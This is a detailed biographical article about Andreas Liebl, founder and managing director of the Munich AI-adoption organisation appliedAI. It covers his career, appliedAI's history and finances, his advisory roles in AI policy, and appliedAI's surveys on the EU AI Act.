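# Andreas Liebl: From McKinsey to Founding appliedAI in Munich

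## Education, McKinsey and the move to UnternehmerTUM

Andreas Liebl is a German manager who runs appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies use artificial intelligence (AI). He founded it in 2017 inside UnternehmerTUM, the centre for innovation and business creation at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). According to TECH Europe's *Andreas Liebl*, a speaker biography for a June 2026 conference, appliedAI works with more than half of the companies in the DAX, the index of Germany's 40 largest listed firms. Liebl also sits on expert bodies that advise governments on how to promote and regulate AI.

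Before appliedAI, Liebl earned an engineering degree, worked as a management consultant at McKinsey and wrote a doctorate on young companies. Few of these steps have firm dates. Most public information about them comes from short speaker biographies, several of which share whole sentences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. University lists and company accounts are better evidence where they exist.

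### UnternehmerTUM and its link to TUM

The name UnternehmerTUM is a pun on *Unternehmertum*, the German word for entrepreneurship, whose last three letters are the university's abbreviation. The businesswoman Susanne Klatten founded the centre in 2002, and according to its *About* page she is still a shareholder and chairs the supervisory board. The centre trains students and researchers in entrepreneurship, helps teams start companies and connects start-ups with established firms. In its *Lagebericht zum 31.12.2022*, the management report and accounts for 2022, the company reported over 5,000 participants and more than 50 fast-growing start-ups a year. The company's website now lists over 17,000 participants and 140 start-ups.

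UnternehmerTUM is an *An-Institut*, a German type of affiliated institute that works closely with a university but is a separate legal entity with its own staff and money. TUM does not own it. In 2022 it had a single shareholder, sales of €10.8 million, donations of €6.2 million and €3.8 million of other income, including public grants. It is linked to the university through people and premises. TUM's president has a seat on the supervisory board. Helmut Schönenberger, co-founder and chief executive of UnternehmerTUM, has also been the university's Vice President Entrepreneurship since January 2020, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Helmut Schönenberger* page.

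The centre is legally a GmbH (*Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung*), the German form of private limited company. One or more managing directors (*Geschäftsführer*) run a GmbH and represent it legally, so the title always applies to a specific company. UnternehmerTUM is a group of companies with similar names, and Liebl held the title in both the non-profit parent, UnternehmerTUM GmbH, and its wholly owned subsidiary, UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH.

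### An engineering diploma and a doctorate on start-ups

Only one of Liebl's biographies mentions his first degree. Rise of AI's *Dr. Andreas Liebl*, an older biography from an AI conference, lists a "Diploma in Engineering", presumably the *Diplom-Ingenieur* that German universities awarded before they moved to bachelor's and master's degrees. It doesn't give the subject, university or year. The university may have been TUM, given what followed, but this is only a guess.

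His doctorate is much better documented. Holger Patzelt, who has held TUM's Chair of Entrepreneurship since 2010, chaired Liebl's supervisory committee from 2013 to 2016, according to TUM's *Curriculum Vitae* for Patzelt. The topic was "Organizational identity development in new firms". Patzelt left the end date open for students who were still working on their doctorates, so Liebl probably finished in 2016. The older Rise of AI biography calls the doctorate a "PhD in Economics", which is imprecise because the subject was entrepreneurship and Patzelt's chair belongs to TUM's School of Management. The TUM Entrepreneurship Research Institute's *ERI Team* page lists Liebl among the institute's alumni, with UnternehmerTUM as his new affiliation.

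Organisational identity is how the members of an organisation would describe who they are as a group. Most researchers start from the definition Stuart Albert and David Whetten proposed in 1985, that identity is whatever members consider central, distinctive and lasting about their organisation. Culture, a related but separate idea, covers the shared values and habits that shape how people work, whether or not anyone thinks they define the company. A software firm might have a culture of working late and an identity as "the company that makes hospitals safer".

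New firms are hard to fit into this theory. A six-month-old company has no lasting characteristics yet, and its founders may still be changing the product, the customers and the team. A researcher who wants to know how an identity forms has to observe it as it forms, because founders asked years later may give too neat an account. This may help explain why Liebl followed his companies over time. According to UnternehmerTUM's profile of him (2018), he followed 120 young companies over a year to study their culture and identity.

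None of his biographies gives the title of the thesis, how he chose the 120 companies, how he measured identity or what he found. With that many companies, he is more likely to have used repeated questionnaires than close observation, though this is an inference from the number alone. In a year he could see a young company's identity change, but he could hardly tell whether the change would last.

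*Early founding conditions, environmental events, and the development of organizational identity* (Domurath, Patzelt and Liebl, 2016) took up the same theme for the Babson College Entrepreneurship Research Conference in Bodø, Norway, in June 2016. Anne Domurath, the first author, had completed her own doctorate under Patzelt in 2012, on how new ventures expand abroad. TUM's library lists the paper as peer-reviewed but has no abstract. Judging by its title, the paper examines how the circumstances of a firm's founding and later events in its surroundings influence the young firm's identity. It probably used Liebl's 120 start-ups, given the overlap in topic and timing, but the library entry does not describe the data. Patzelt's list of publications, which runs to about the end of 2016, includes no journal article with Liebl as co-author, so the paper does not seem to have led quickly to one.

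The doctorate also brought Liebl physically close to his next employer. The institute and UnternehmerTUM have shared a building on the Garching research campus, north of Munich, since May 2015, about midway through his doctoral years. Stefan Drüssler, who began a doctorate with Patzelt in 2013 on organizational culture in new ventures, also went to UnternehmerTUM, and by 2022 both men were managing directors of the parent company.

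### Five years at McKinsey

Liebl spent five years at McKinsey, the American management consultancy, and several biographies give this figure. TECH Europe describes his position as "consultant". His biographies don't specify which office he worked from, which industries he advised or how senior he became.

Sources differ on how Liebl's five years at McKinsey fit with his doctorate. According to UnternehmerTUM's 2018 profile, he worked at McKinsey for five years "and in the meantime earned his doctorate". In CogX's *Andreas Liebl*, a biography for a London technology festival, he worked for McKinsey for five years "and did his PhD" at TUM, which reads as if one followed the other. Knowledge4Innovation's *Andreas Liebl*, from a Brussels policy forum, has the same wording.

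This looks more like editing than a real disagreement. The CogX text is otherwise nearly identical to the 2018 profile, including the number of appliedAI partners (26), so the two probably come from one original. Consultancies in Germany also commonly give younger staff leave for a doctorate, and the institute's alumni list has five people whose new affiliation is McKinsey. The 2018 profile is more specific and came from Liebl's employer, so it deserves somewhat more weight.

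If Liebl did his doctorate while at McKinsey and moved to UnternehmerTUM soon after finishing it in 2016, he would have joined the consultancy in about 2011 or 2012. If he left McKinsey before starting the doctorate in 2013, he would have joined in about 2008. Neither date has direct support.

According to the older Rise of AI biography, Liebl also "founded two startups before joining UnternehmerTUM", but it names neither company. The claim is missing from the 2018 profile, where a start-up centre would have had good reason to mention it, and from Rise of AI's later *Dr. Andreas Liebl* page. It may still be true, since speaker biographies get shorter as careers get longer, and they tend to drop student ventures and companies that closed early first. But with one source and no company names, it should count as unconfirmed.

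### The McKinsey study of AI in Germany

Liebl's first public statements on AI also had a connection to McKinsey. Munich Startup's news item on the 2017 launch, *UnternehmerTUM launches Applied AI initiative*, quoted him calling AI "the resource of the future" and said he had "accompanied" a recent McKinsey study. The article did not name the study, but it was very probably *Smartening up with artificial intelligence*, McKinsey's report on what AI could do for Germany and its industrial sector, because one of the article's figures matches the report.

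"Accompanied" is vague, as is the German *begleitet* that it probably translates. It could mean that Liebl worked on the study as a McKinsey consultant, or that he commented on it as an outside expert from UnternehmerTUM. McKinsey's summary of the report names no contributors. An earlier news item, Munich Startup's *Artificial Intelligence*, quoted two McKinsey partners, Harald Bauer and Matthias Breunig, but did not mention Liebl. It is also unclear when he left the firm. He could have worked on the 2017 report as a McKinsey consultant if he left in 2016 or 2017, but not if he had left by 2013. The evidence shows only that he contributed in some capacity.

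The launch article said AI would raise German productivity by "up to 1.4 percent annually", which is the top of the 0.8 to 1.4 percent range in McKinsey's study. It also said AI systems could automate "over 60 percent of all jobs" in Germany. McKinsey's summary contains no such figure, and the wording is probably a garbled version of a different result. In January 2017 the firm's research arm had estimated that in about 60 percent of occupations, existing technology could take over at least 30 percent of the activities. That is a much weaker claim, since a bookkeeper who hands a third of the work to software still has a job.

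Munich Startup's earlier report contained a smaller error. It said that early use of AI could make Germany's economic output in 2030 up to 4 percent, or €160 billion, higher than it would be without AI. In McKinsey's summary, the 4 percent is how far Germany could exceed its 2030 output *target* if it were among the earliest adopters. That target already relied on productivity gains for about a third of the planned growth, and McKinsey expected automation to supply much of those gains. The 4 percent is therefore in addition to the gains from AI already included in the target.

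There is no sign that Liebl supplied the 60 percent figure. Speaking to UnternehmerTUM in 2018, he discussed activities rather than whole jobs, as McKinsey did, and said AI could take over predictable tasks and leave people the creative ones. He was less optimistic than McKinsey about the result, expecting a few people to work and earn a lot while many worked and earned little. He thought society would need new models early on to keep that gap from growing.

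### Posts at UnternehmerTUM

None of Liebl's biographies gives the date he joined UnternehmerTUM. He was there by the launch of appliedAI in 2017, when Munich Startup called him the initiative's project manager. If he finished his doctorate first, as the alumni list suggests, he joined in 2016 or 2017, but he may have started the job before finishing the doctorate.

The profile of 23 May 2018 is the first dated evidence that Liebl was managing director of UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH. He may have held the post for some time by then, since a project manager of one initiative can also be managing director of the company around it. The subsidiary helps established companies identify, develop and implement new lines of business, selling them the group's knowledge of start-ups. This work was an obvious fit for a former consultant with a doctorate on young companies, and a programme to help industrial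 firms with AI was close to what the subsidiary already did.

He later also became a managing director of the parent, UnternehmerTUM GmbH. The Knowledge4Innovation biography, which lists him in that role, dates from when appliedAI had 50 partners, and so from after the 2018 profile. It also gives his affiliation as UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH, so he may have held both posts at once. The 2022 accounts list him as one of the parent's six managing directors that year. Four of the six are listed with a functional title, such as chief financial officer, but the accounts give no such title or appointment date for Liebl.

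The end of the appointment is easier to date. The company took note of Liebl's resignation in a resolution of 3 August 2022, about a month after appliedAI had left UnternehmerTUM to become a separate company. The German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), a lobby register entry from November of that year, lists five managing directors for UnternehmerTUM GmbH, none of them Liebl. The caption of a group photograph on UnternehmerTUM's website still places him on the "Management Board" alongside Christian Mohr, whom the company appointed only in October 2022. But the caption also includes Philipp Gerbert, whom the accounts do not list as a managing director, so "Management Board" evidently includes people who are not the company's legal representatives.

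## appliedAI from its founding in 2017 to the present

### The launch and the first partners

UnternehmerTUM announced the initiative in 2017 under the name "Applied.AI", with the American chip company NVIDIA as strategic partner. Munich Startup's launch article is undated but probably appeared in the second half of that year. *Artificial intelligence is the key to our future viability*, Munich Startup's report on the initiative's public presentation in April 2018, dates the announcement to "a few months ago".

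Ten large companies had signed up by the launch: the insurers Allianz and Munich Re, the carmaker BMW, the chipmaker Infineon, Wacker Chemie and Linde from the chemical industry, the technology groups Siemens and Giesecke & Devrient, the software company SAP and the consultancy Porsche Consulting. Eight of them had their headquarters in or near Munich. UnternehmerTUM planned courses and meetups that anyone could join, and projects on robots, self-driving vehicles and how people work with machines. Liebl expected about 3,000 participants in the first year, but later accounts don't give the actual number.

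Google joined in early 2018. PR Newswire's *Google to Invest in Science "Made in Germany"* (2018) dates Google's research agreement with TUM to 16 February. According to TUM, Google's Munich office would also put about €250,000 into appliedAI over three years, in money, materials and staff. That is a little over €80,000 a year, roughly the cost of one skilled employee, so Google's name was probably worth more to the initiative than its contribution.

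On 11 April 2018 UnternehmerTUM presented appliedAI at a press conference. By then it had 26 partners and the support of Franz Josef Pschierer, Bavaria's economics minister. UnternehmerTUM (2018) published a group photograph whose caption names nine of the ten original companies. BMW is missing, but it may still have been a partner, since UnternehmerTUM named only some of them.

The initiative's premise was that companies new to AI would learn faster together than alone. Partners exchanged experience, sent staff to courses and built prototypes to test whether ideas were feasible. They could use hardware they did not own and consult experts on site at a laboratory in Garching. NVIDIA contributed graphics processors (GPUs), which suit AI training because they do many calculations at once. More than 100 students also took part.

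UnternehmerTUM called the platform "open, non-profit and neutral". Its partners included NVIDIA, which sells AI chips, and Google, which sells AI software and computing power. Both had an interest in what the other partners bought, which made neutrality hard to guarantee. There is no evidence that either company steered appliedAI's advice.

The partner programme later became more structured. In appliedAI's *Vom KI Hype in die Realität*, a press release issued after the 2022 reorganisation, Liebl described separate learning paths for strategy, organisational change and technology. He wanted them to reach specialists and ordinary teams as well as the head of a company's AI department. He also said that partners should benefit from one another's strengths as well as from appliedAI's expertise.

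### What "founder" means here

appliedAI's *Trusted AI Technology from Germany for Europe* states that Liebl founded the organisation in 2017 "as a division of UnternehmerTUM". A person who founds a company usually registers it, owns part of it and risks money on it. Liebl started a department. UnternehmerTUM already had the legal entity, the premises and the contacts with industry, and he was an employee with a senior post there. When appliedAI became a separate company in 2022, its two shareholders were both companies, so Liebl holds no direct stake in it. The press release on the partner programme uses the German verb *aufgebaut* ("built up"), which describes his part more exactly.

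Liebl built appliedAI with Alexander Waldmann, who was working on AI at UnternehmerTUM in 2017, when a TUM event programme listed him as "Visionary Lead for Artificial Intelligence & Mixed Reality". In the April 2018 photograph, only he and Liebl are affiliated with appliedAI. It is unclear which of them had the idea first, or how they divided the work. Liebl led the initiative and spoke for it publicly, and every later account credits him alone.

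### Liebl's case for applied AI

Liebl explained his reasons in the May 2018 interview with UnternehmerTUM. He argued that Germany had a lot of AI research, but that a gap remained between research and use. "You don't have a competitive advantage just by doing research," he said. In his view, the advantage went to the country that put the latest technology into products fastest.

Liebl didn't explain why research alone gives no advantage, but the likely reason is that researchers publish most of their results, so competitors abroad can use them too. His emphasis on speed is the weaker part of the argument, because if every company adopts the same tools, fast adoption only keeps a firm level with its rivals. He made a similar distinction in an undated interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, Germany's national network of AI experts. He said a company has to decide whether to use AI as a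 standard tool, as its competitors probably do, or to stand out with it.

In the 2018 interview, Liebl also said that automation had mainly replaced physical work for 150 years and was now reaching knowledge work. He wanted AI to support people rather than replace them, and gave the example of software that helps doctors detect skin cancer from images. But he expected automation to widen the gap between rich and poor. His two aims conflict, since a country that adopts AI as fast as possible has less time to deal with the effects on jobs and pay. Liebl's answer was that appliedAI should promote political and social debate as well as new products, though he proposed no specific policy.

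### Why company prototypes stall

In the Plattform Lernende Systeme interview, Liebl said that many companies' AI prototypes never go into use because the companies set the projects up as prototypes from the beginning. He said the technology exists, and the company usually gets the data it needs after some time. Its specialists then train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and the prototype works.

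A prototype can run on historical data that someone has collected and cleaned, but a product has to work with live data, which may contain errors, and it needs a stable system that people can maintain for years. For example, a model that predicts when a machine will fail may do well in a test on last year's records. Once it is used in the factory, a sensor may break or a supplier may change a part, and someone has to notice and fix the model. If the company has no budget or staff for that, the project ends after the demonstration.

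Liebl also blamed the way companies manage AI. In ordinary software projects, a client specifies what the program should do and developers deliver it. AI projects are more experimental. A first version might be 70 or 80 percent accurate and improve later, and managers have to accept that uncertainty. Specialists are also scarce. Liebl said that if every department starts its own small application, the company never gets beyond prototypes and the specialists soon leave.

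A company takes a risk if it pays for a full product before it knows whether the model will be accurate enough. Liebl's advice therefore makes most sense if the company plans early for live data and maintenance but still tests the model before it spends most of the money. Liebl gave no figures on how many prototypes fail, and he led an organisation that sold help with this problem. Still, his explanation is specific enough for a company to check against its own projects.

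### The 2022 joint venture

In 2022 appliedAI left UnternehmerTUM and became a separate company. The best source for the details is *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2022*, a report by the accounting firm REVISA Andresen on the new company's first accounts.

On 30 June UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH transferred the appliedAI business to an existing company, UnternehmerTUM Solutions GmbH. IPAI Management GmbH, which operates the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) in Heilbronn, paid in €25 million in cash on 1 July. The shareholders changed the name of UnternehmerTUM Solutions GmbH to appliedAI Initiative GmbH on 18 July. Under articles of association dated 21 July, UnternehmerTUM Projekt GmbH and IPAI Management GmbH each hold half of its share capital, or €25,100.

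A valuation report put the appliedAI business at €25 million, the same amount IPAI paid. An equal split required the two contributions to match, and the auditors do not name the valuer or the method. It is therefore safer to treat the figure as the price the two owners agreed on than as an independent estimate of appliedAI's value.

UnternehmerTUM said it wanted the venture to pool forces to counter China and the United States in AI. Money probably mattered too, given the size of IPAI's payment. Most of appliedAI's staff moved to the new company, along with publicly funded projects such as KI-Transfer, which helps smaller firms adopt AI. The separation cost UnternehmerTUM €1.1 million. Liebl became managing director of the new company together with Moritz Gräter, who also heads IPAI. He gave up his post at the UnternehmerTUM parent company that August.

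IPAI, founded in 2021, is a platform and planned campus for applied AI. According to a letter of intent between IPAI and Cyber Valley, an AI research network in Baden-Württemberg, the state provided initial funding. The letter lists the other supporters as the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, the Schwarz Group (which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland), the city of Heilbronn and the city's housing company, Stadtsiedlung Heilbronn. UnternehmerTUM's 2022 report describes the joint venture as one with the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, although the legal shareholder is IPAI Management GmbH.

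Construction of the campus began in October 2025, and the first buildings should be ready by the end of 2027. IPAI already has more than 80 members and partners, according to Euro Security's *IPAI expands partner network for AI transformation in Europe*. Within this network, appliedAI offers strategy advice, assessments of companies' progress with AI, and plans for individual applications. Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's IT division, offers cloud computing to the same companies. appliedAI's co-owner therefore has close ties to a company that sells what appliedAI's clients need, which raises the same question about neutrality as the early partnerships with NVIDIA and Google.

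### The non-profit institute

The appliedAI Institute for Europe gGmbH also dates from 2022. It is a subsidiary of the appliedAI Initiative in Munich. As a gGmbH, a type of limited company, it must use its money for charitable purposes. The parent company sells services to businesses, while the institute does research and offers free courses and materials. In June 2026, for example, the institute advertised a free session on machine learning, language models and AI agents at IPAI's premises.

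Liebl and Frauke Goll ran the institute with support from the non-profit company KI-Stiftung Heilbronn ("AI Foundation Heilbronn"). *appliedAI Institute for Europe*, a profile for the scientific programming conference EuroSciPy, gives the same account as the institute's own material, probably because the institute wrote both.

Almost all the institute's money comes from one donor. REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2025* records €6.6 million in donations for 2025, about 96 percent of the institute's income. The German Bundestag's lobby register entry of 1 July 2026 lists the donor as IPAI Foundation gGmbH. This is probably KI-Stiftung Heilbronn under a new name, because the IPAI Foundation started in Heilbronn in April 2025 and has the same role for the institute, but neither document confirms it. Either way, the institute depends on the same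 Heilbronn network that owns half of its parent company.

The register entry also lists a Bavarian grant of about €1.1 million for 2025. The audited accounts contain no income of that size apart from the donations, so the figure may be what the state approved rather than what it paid that year.

### Who runs the two companies

Liebl is managing director of both companies, according to their most recent lobby register entries, from July 2026. He now appears to be the institute's only managing director. Goll was still listed as one in the German Bundestag entry of 2 October 2025 but not in the entry of 1 July 2026, so she probably stepped down between those dates.

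Two sources list Liebl as a managing director of appliedAI Initiative GmbH, but they disagree about Gräter. The legal notice on appliedAI's website named both Liebl and Gräter in June 2026. The company's entry in the German Bundestag's register, dated 23 July 2026, lists only Liebl as managing director, alongside the finance director, Rade Milinkovic, who can sign for the company but is not a managing director. Gräter may have left in between, or one of the sources may be out of date. The register entry is the better guide because it is newer and the company had just completed its annual update.

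### Size and finances

appliedAI grew quickly after 2022 but lost money every year. The figures below come from the audits of the appliedAI Initiative GmbH and leave out the institute.

| Year | Revenue | Loss | Cash at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €4.6 million | €0.9 million | €23.7 million |
| 2023 | €6.1 million | €5.4 million | €18.0 million |
| 2024 | €8.8 million | €8.8 million | €6.9 million |
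| 2025 | €10.1 million | €2.9 million | €4.8 million |

Hiring was the main cause of the early losses. REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2023* gives an average of 94 employees for that year, against 35 in 2022. The 2022 average understates the company's size after the transfer, because the company had almost no staff before July. In 2023 salaries and related costs came to €9.1 million, well above revenue. About a fifth of that revenue came from the institute, a subsidiary that paid the company for services such as accounting and marketing. The company also received €3.6 million in grants, mainly from Bavaria.

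By the end of 2025, accumulated losses had used up €18.1 million, most of what IPAI had paid in. The company began cutting staff in the third quarter of 2024, according to REVISA Andresen's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses und des Lageberichts*, the audit for 2025. The cuts and more client work reduced the loss by two thirds in a year. Management expects to break even on operations in 2026. At the 2025 rate of decline, the remaining cash would last a little over two years.

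Public money is still important, though it's hard to tell exactly how much the company gets. For 2024, the German Bundestag's lobby register lists about €3.6 million from Bavaria for a project that helps medium-sized firms introduce AI. It lists the same amount for 2025, but the auditors reported that grant income fell by €1.4 million that year. At least one of the register figures therefore probably differs from what the company received in the year it covers.

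appliedAI's own numbers are less precise. On a single web page, appliedAI puts its team at "120+ experts", "more than 100 people" and "90+ colleagues". The three figures may come from different years, or some may include the institute. None has a date, so the audited average of 94 for 2023 is the most reliable number, although the company has cut staff since then.

appliedAI had 26 partners in spring 2018 and 50 according to an undated Knowledge4Innovation biography, written while Liebl was still at UnternehmerTUM. In June 2026, TECH Europe instead counted more than 100 institutions a year, which may include one-off clients. appliedAI also claims to have trained over 40,000 people since 2017, but doesn't explain whether it counts short online courses the same as programmes lasting weeks.

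### Is it "Europe's largest"?

In 2018 UnternehmerTUM described appliedAI as one of the biggest initiatives in Europe for applied AI. appliedAI now calls itself "Europe's largest initiative for the application of trustworthy AI technology in companies". A company profile from Bavaria's innovation agency, Bayern Innovativ's *appliedAI Initiative GmbH*, repeats this almost word for word. A trade press report on a partnership with the Munich Center for Machine Learning, elektroniknet's *Combining research+application expertise*, states more cautiously that appliedAI "sees itself as" the largest.

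Nobody gives a criterion for the claim that appliedAI is the largest initiative. Many large consultancies that also help companies use AI are far bigger than a firm with €10 million in revenue. appliedAI could be the largest if "initiative" means a partnership with public or non-profit roots, but that category is narrow and has no clear limits, so the claim is best treated as advertising.

There is also little independent evidence of appliedAI's results. The auditors checked the company's finances but not whether its advice works. No public evaluation appears to compare its clients with similar companies that did not use it. Large firms keep paying for its help, which is some evidence that they find it useful, but they may also value the contacts or the publicity. Published criticism of appliedAI is also hard to find, though this may reflect a lack of outside attention more than the quality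 of its work.

### From prototypes to AI agents

appliedAI's hope of breaking even depends largely on AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan a task and carry it out over many steps. The 2025 audit lists advice on agents as an area of growing demand. Liebl spoke about agents at the TECH conference on 1 June 2026, in a session on why multi-agent systems force companies to rethink all their processes. In these systems, several agents divide up the work. For example, one might write a program while another tests it.

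In the May 2018 interview he had distinguished more sharply between people and machines, saying that AI would not act intuitively or react to unpredictable things "for a long time to come". Eight years later, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they change their approach when they meet unforeseen errors. Whether this counts as intuition depends on the definition, but his claim about unpredictable things no longer holds for much computer-based work.

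Liebl was more cautious elsewhere in the same interview, saying that nobody could foresee where things would stand in ten years if AI systems could learn and improve independently. His second session at the 2026 conference was a workshop on that uncertainty, in which participants tested their company's strategy against three scenarios for the future of AI.

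## Advisory roles on German, European and international AI policy

The expert bodies through which Liebl has advised governments cannot make binding rules. His most direct contribution to the debate on AI law came through appliedAI's studies of the EU AI Act.

### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is an initiative through which governments ask outside experts to study how countries can develop and use AI responsibly. Germany and 14 other founding members launched it in June 2020. Under the founding terms published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, membership creates no legally binding rights or obligations, so governments can ignore the experts' proposals.

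Liebl was one of the first members of GPAI's Working Group on Innovation and Commercialization. *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work*, by the group's co-chairs, Soulié-Fogelman and Gagné, lists him among its 28 experts in 2020. Their task was to study how companies and research organisations could turn AI research into products, and what governments should and should not do to help. He was still a member in November 2022, according to GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group Report* (2022). Each member government nominated one or two experts, and the report lists two from Germany, so the German government probably nominated him.

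Other experts led the group's three projects in 2022, on AI in small firms, intellectual property and farming. Liebl's known work for the group is a fourth project, "Boosting Innovation while Regulating AI", which he led in 2023 with Sergio Álvarez Teleña, a Spanish member. They examined how governments can limit the harm AI does without holding back innovation.

The project grew out of a private session at GPAI's Paris summit in November 2021, for which the group drafted principles for AI regulation. According to the 2022 plan, the experts would collect examples of how countries and institutions help companies innovate while complying with AI rules. They would also describe regulatory approaches clearly enough for a company to see what each means for its technology. They would propose indicators of a rule's likely effects and publish the underlying assumptions and data so that governments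 could adapt the calculation.

The plan's aim was a library of tools, with examples from poorer countries as well as rich ones. It explicitly ruled out recommending a "best" policy or writing standards. One weakness is that it mentions indicators for regulation's effects on innovation and commercialisation but none for the harm a rule prevents. A safety test that delayed a product by six months would count as a drawback, with no record of the accidents it prevented. The group intended to work with GPAI's experts on responsible AI, which might have corrected this.

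In late 2022, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* made broader recommendations to governments. Liebl was one of four people from his working group who advised on the report. It recommended that governments consider "either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines". It also called for programmes to help small firms adopt AI, and for AI training for the general public as well as graduate students.

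### The steering committee claim

Three biographies also list Liebl as a member of GPAI's steering committee: the later one from Rise of AI, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Dr. Andreas Liebl Speakerprofil*, and *Andreas Liebl* from the start-up conference Bits & Pretzels. This would have been a more influential post than a working group seat. According to GPAI, the committee had five government and six non-government members, drew up work plans and set up the working groups.

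Liebl was not among the first committee's expert members listed by ActuIA, a French AI news site, after the December 2020 summit. He could have joined later, since at least two of the three biographies date from 2022 or after. But GPAI's 2022 annual report lists him in a different role, on the advisory group of its editorial committee. GPAI also had steering groups for individual projects, so the biographies may mislabel one of these bodies as the steering committee.

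Other biographies describe smaller roles. *Dr. Andreas Liebl*, on the German online learning platform KI-Campus, describes him as a member and expert. Imagination in Action's *Andreas Liebl*, written for a 2024 event in Davos, describes him as "managing the topic of innovation and regulation", which fits the 2023 project. The steering committee claim remains unconfirmed until a GPAI list naming him is found.

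In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI and kept its name. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes a new structure with a ministerial council, a plenary that approves the work programme, and a steering group that prepares the plenary's decisions. More than 500 experts now belong to one community, divided into new working groups. The only sign that Liebl still has a role is his June 2026 biography from TECH Europe, which describes him as a GPAI expert on innovation and regulation but may be out of date.

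### Advisory work in Germany

Plattform Lernende Systeme, the expert network that interviewed Liebl, gives advice but has no regulatory power. Its steering committee sets the priorities, and the federal research ministry appoints the members, according to the platform's *Steering committee*. Liebl probably belonged to working group 4, which deals with business models, but the evidence is thin. The file name of the platform's photograph of him begins with "AG4", and AG is the usual German abbreviation for a working group. It is unclear when he joined, but the June 2026 biography still lists the platform among his advisory roles.

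His position at the Bavarian AI Council (*Bayerischer KI-Rat*) is better documented. The council first met on 22 December 2020. According to Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Staatsregierung etabliert hochkarätig besetzten KI-Rat* (2020), three state ministries appointed its 21 members. The members advise politicians on AI strategy and write guidelines for the Bavarian AI Agency, which connects AI researchers and companies in the state. Bayerischer KI-Rat's *AI Made in Bavaria* does not include Liebl in its list of the first members, a third each from universities, research institutes and business.

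He was not an appointed member in November 2024 either. Preißer (2024), in a presentation for the AI Agency, omits him from the list of members but elsewhere calls him a "permanent guest" of the council, a title also held by the head of Bayern Innovativ, the state's innovation agency. A permanent guest presumably attends meetings regularly without a ministerial appointment or a vote. The missing vote may matter little, because the council only gives advice and a guest who speaks at every meeting can still influence the result. The June 2026 biography lists the council among Liebl's advisory roles but doesn't specify whether he is a guest or a member.

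Liebl also helped with the agency's *KI-Kompass* ("AI Compass"), a free online guide for small and medium-sized firms. He was one of three experts responsible for its strategy topic, alongside a partner at the consultancy PwC and a manager at BMW. The guide was still under construction at the time of the presentation.

### European partnerships

The older Rise of AI biography describes Liebl as "part of a European applied AI alliance". The lower-case letters and the word "a" suggest that this is a loose description rather than an organisation's name. It probably refers to appliedAI's partnerships with similar organisations abroad. According to UnternehmerTUM's *Mapping the AI startup ecosystem in Europe*, appliedAI worked with three Swedish organisations on a database of AI start-ups to help companies find suppliers they could trust. The database first covered Germany, Sweden and France.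 When Dutch and Norwegian partners joined, Liebl said in an appliedAI press release that the earlier partnerships had already led to several other international projects.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs a forum with a very similar name. data.europa.eu's *The Apply AI Alliance* describes it as a place for companies and officials to discuss how Europe adopts AI. The Commission created it in 2025, years after Liebl's biography appeared, so it can't be the same body. None of his biographies mentions a formal post with an EU institution.

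### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal, but their makers must manage the risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Chatbots and some other systems only have transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with a machine. Most other software, such as spam filters, has few or no duties under the Act.

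The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Under that proposal, they would not yet apply in late 2026. The Commission's advice on which systems count as high-risk was also late. According to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission was consulting on a draft until 23 July 2026.

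### What appliedAI's studies found

Liebl set out his view of the AI Act in December 2022, while the EU was still negotiating it. In appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey*, he and Till Klein, who led the organisation's work on trustworthy AI, argued that the debate paid too much attention to risks and too little to what AI could do for areas such as healthcare. They warned that Europe would lose its ability to innovate and have to live with technology designed by others. The survey's slides nonetheless endorse the law's aim of AI based on European values. According to the summary published by KI Bundesverband, the German AI association, the EU should also offer companies substantial support if it kept the draft as it was.

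The survey covered 113 AI start-ups in several EU countries. ActuIA reported that about 33 percent classed their own system as high-risk and another 15 percent were unsure. The survey's partners summarised this as 33 to 50 percent, compared with the 5 to 15 percent that the Commission had assumed. Of the investors surveyed, 73 percent expected the Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive. appliedAI puts the number of investors at 15 and ActuIA at 7. Fifteen is more plausible, because 11 out of 15 is 73 percent and no whole number out of 7 gives that result.

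The investor result therefore rests on about 11 people's predictions. *Artificial Intelligence Act will reduce the competitiveness of the European AI ecosystem* (2022), an announcement by the Digital Poland Foundation, one of the survey's partners, presents those predictions as fact in its title. The start-ups' answers are also uncertain, because they were interpreting a draft law that 35 percent of them had not known about before the survey. The comparison with the Commission's estimate is not quite fair, since the Commission estimated the share among all AI systems. Start-ups may build more medical or recruitment software than the market as a whole, in which case both figures could be right.

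appliedAI's next study looked at individual systems. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 106 AI systems that companies might use, in areas such as personnel and production, under the drafts then being negotiated. It put 18 percent in the high-risk class and 42 percent in the low-risk class. For the other 40 percent, the drafts were too vague to decide. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. Most of the doubtful cases involved critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement.

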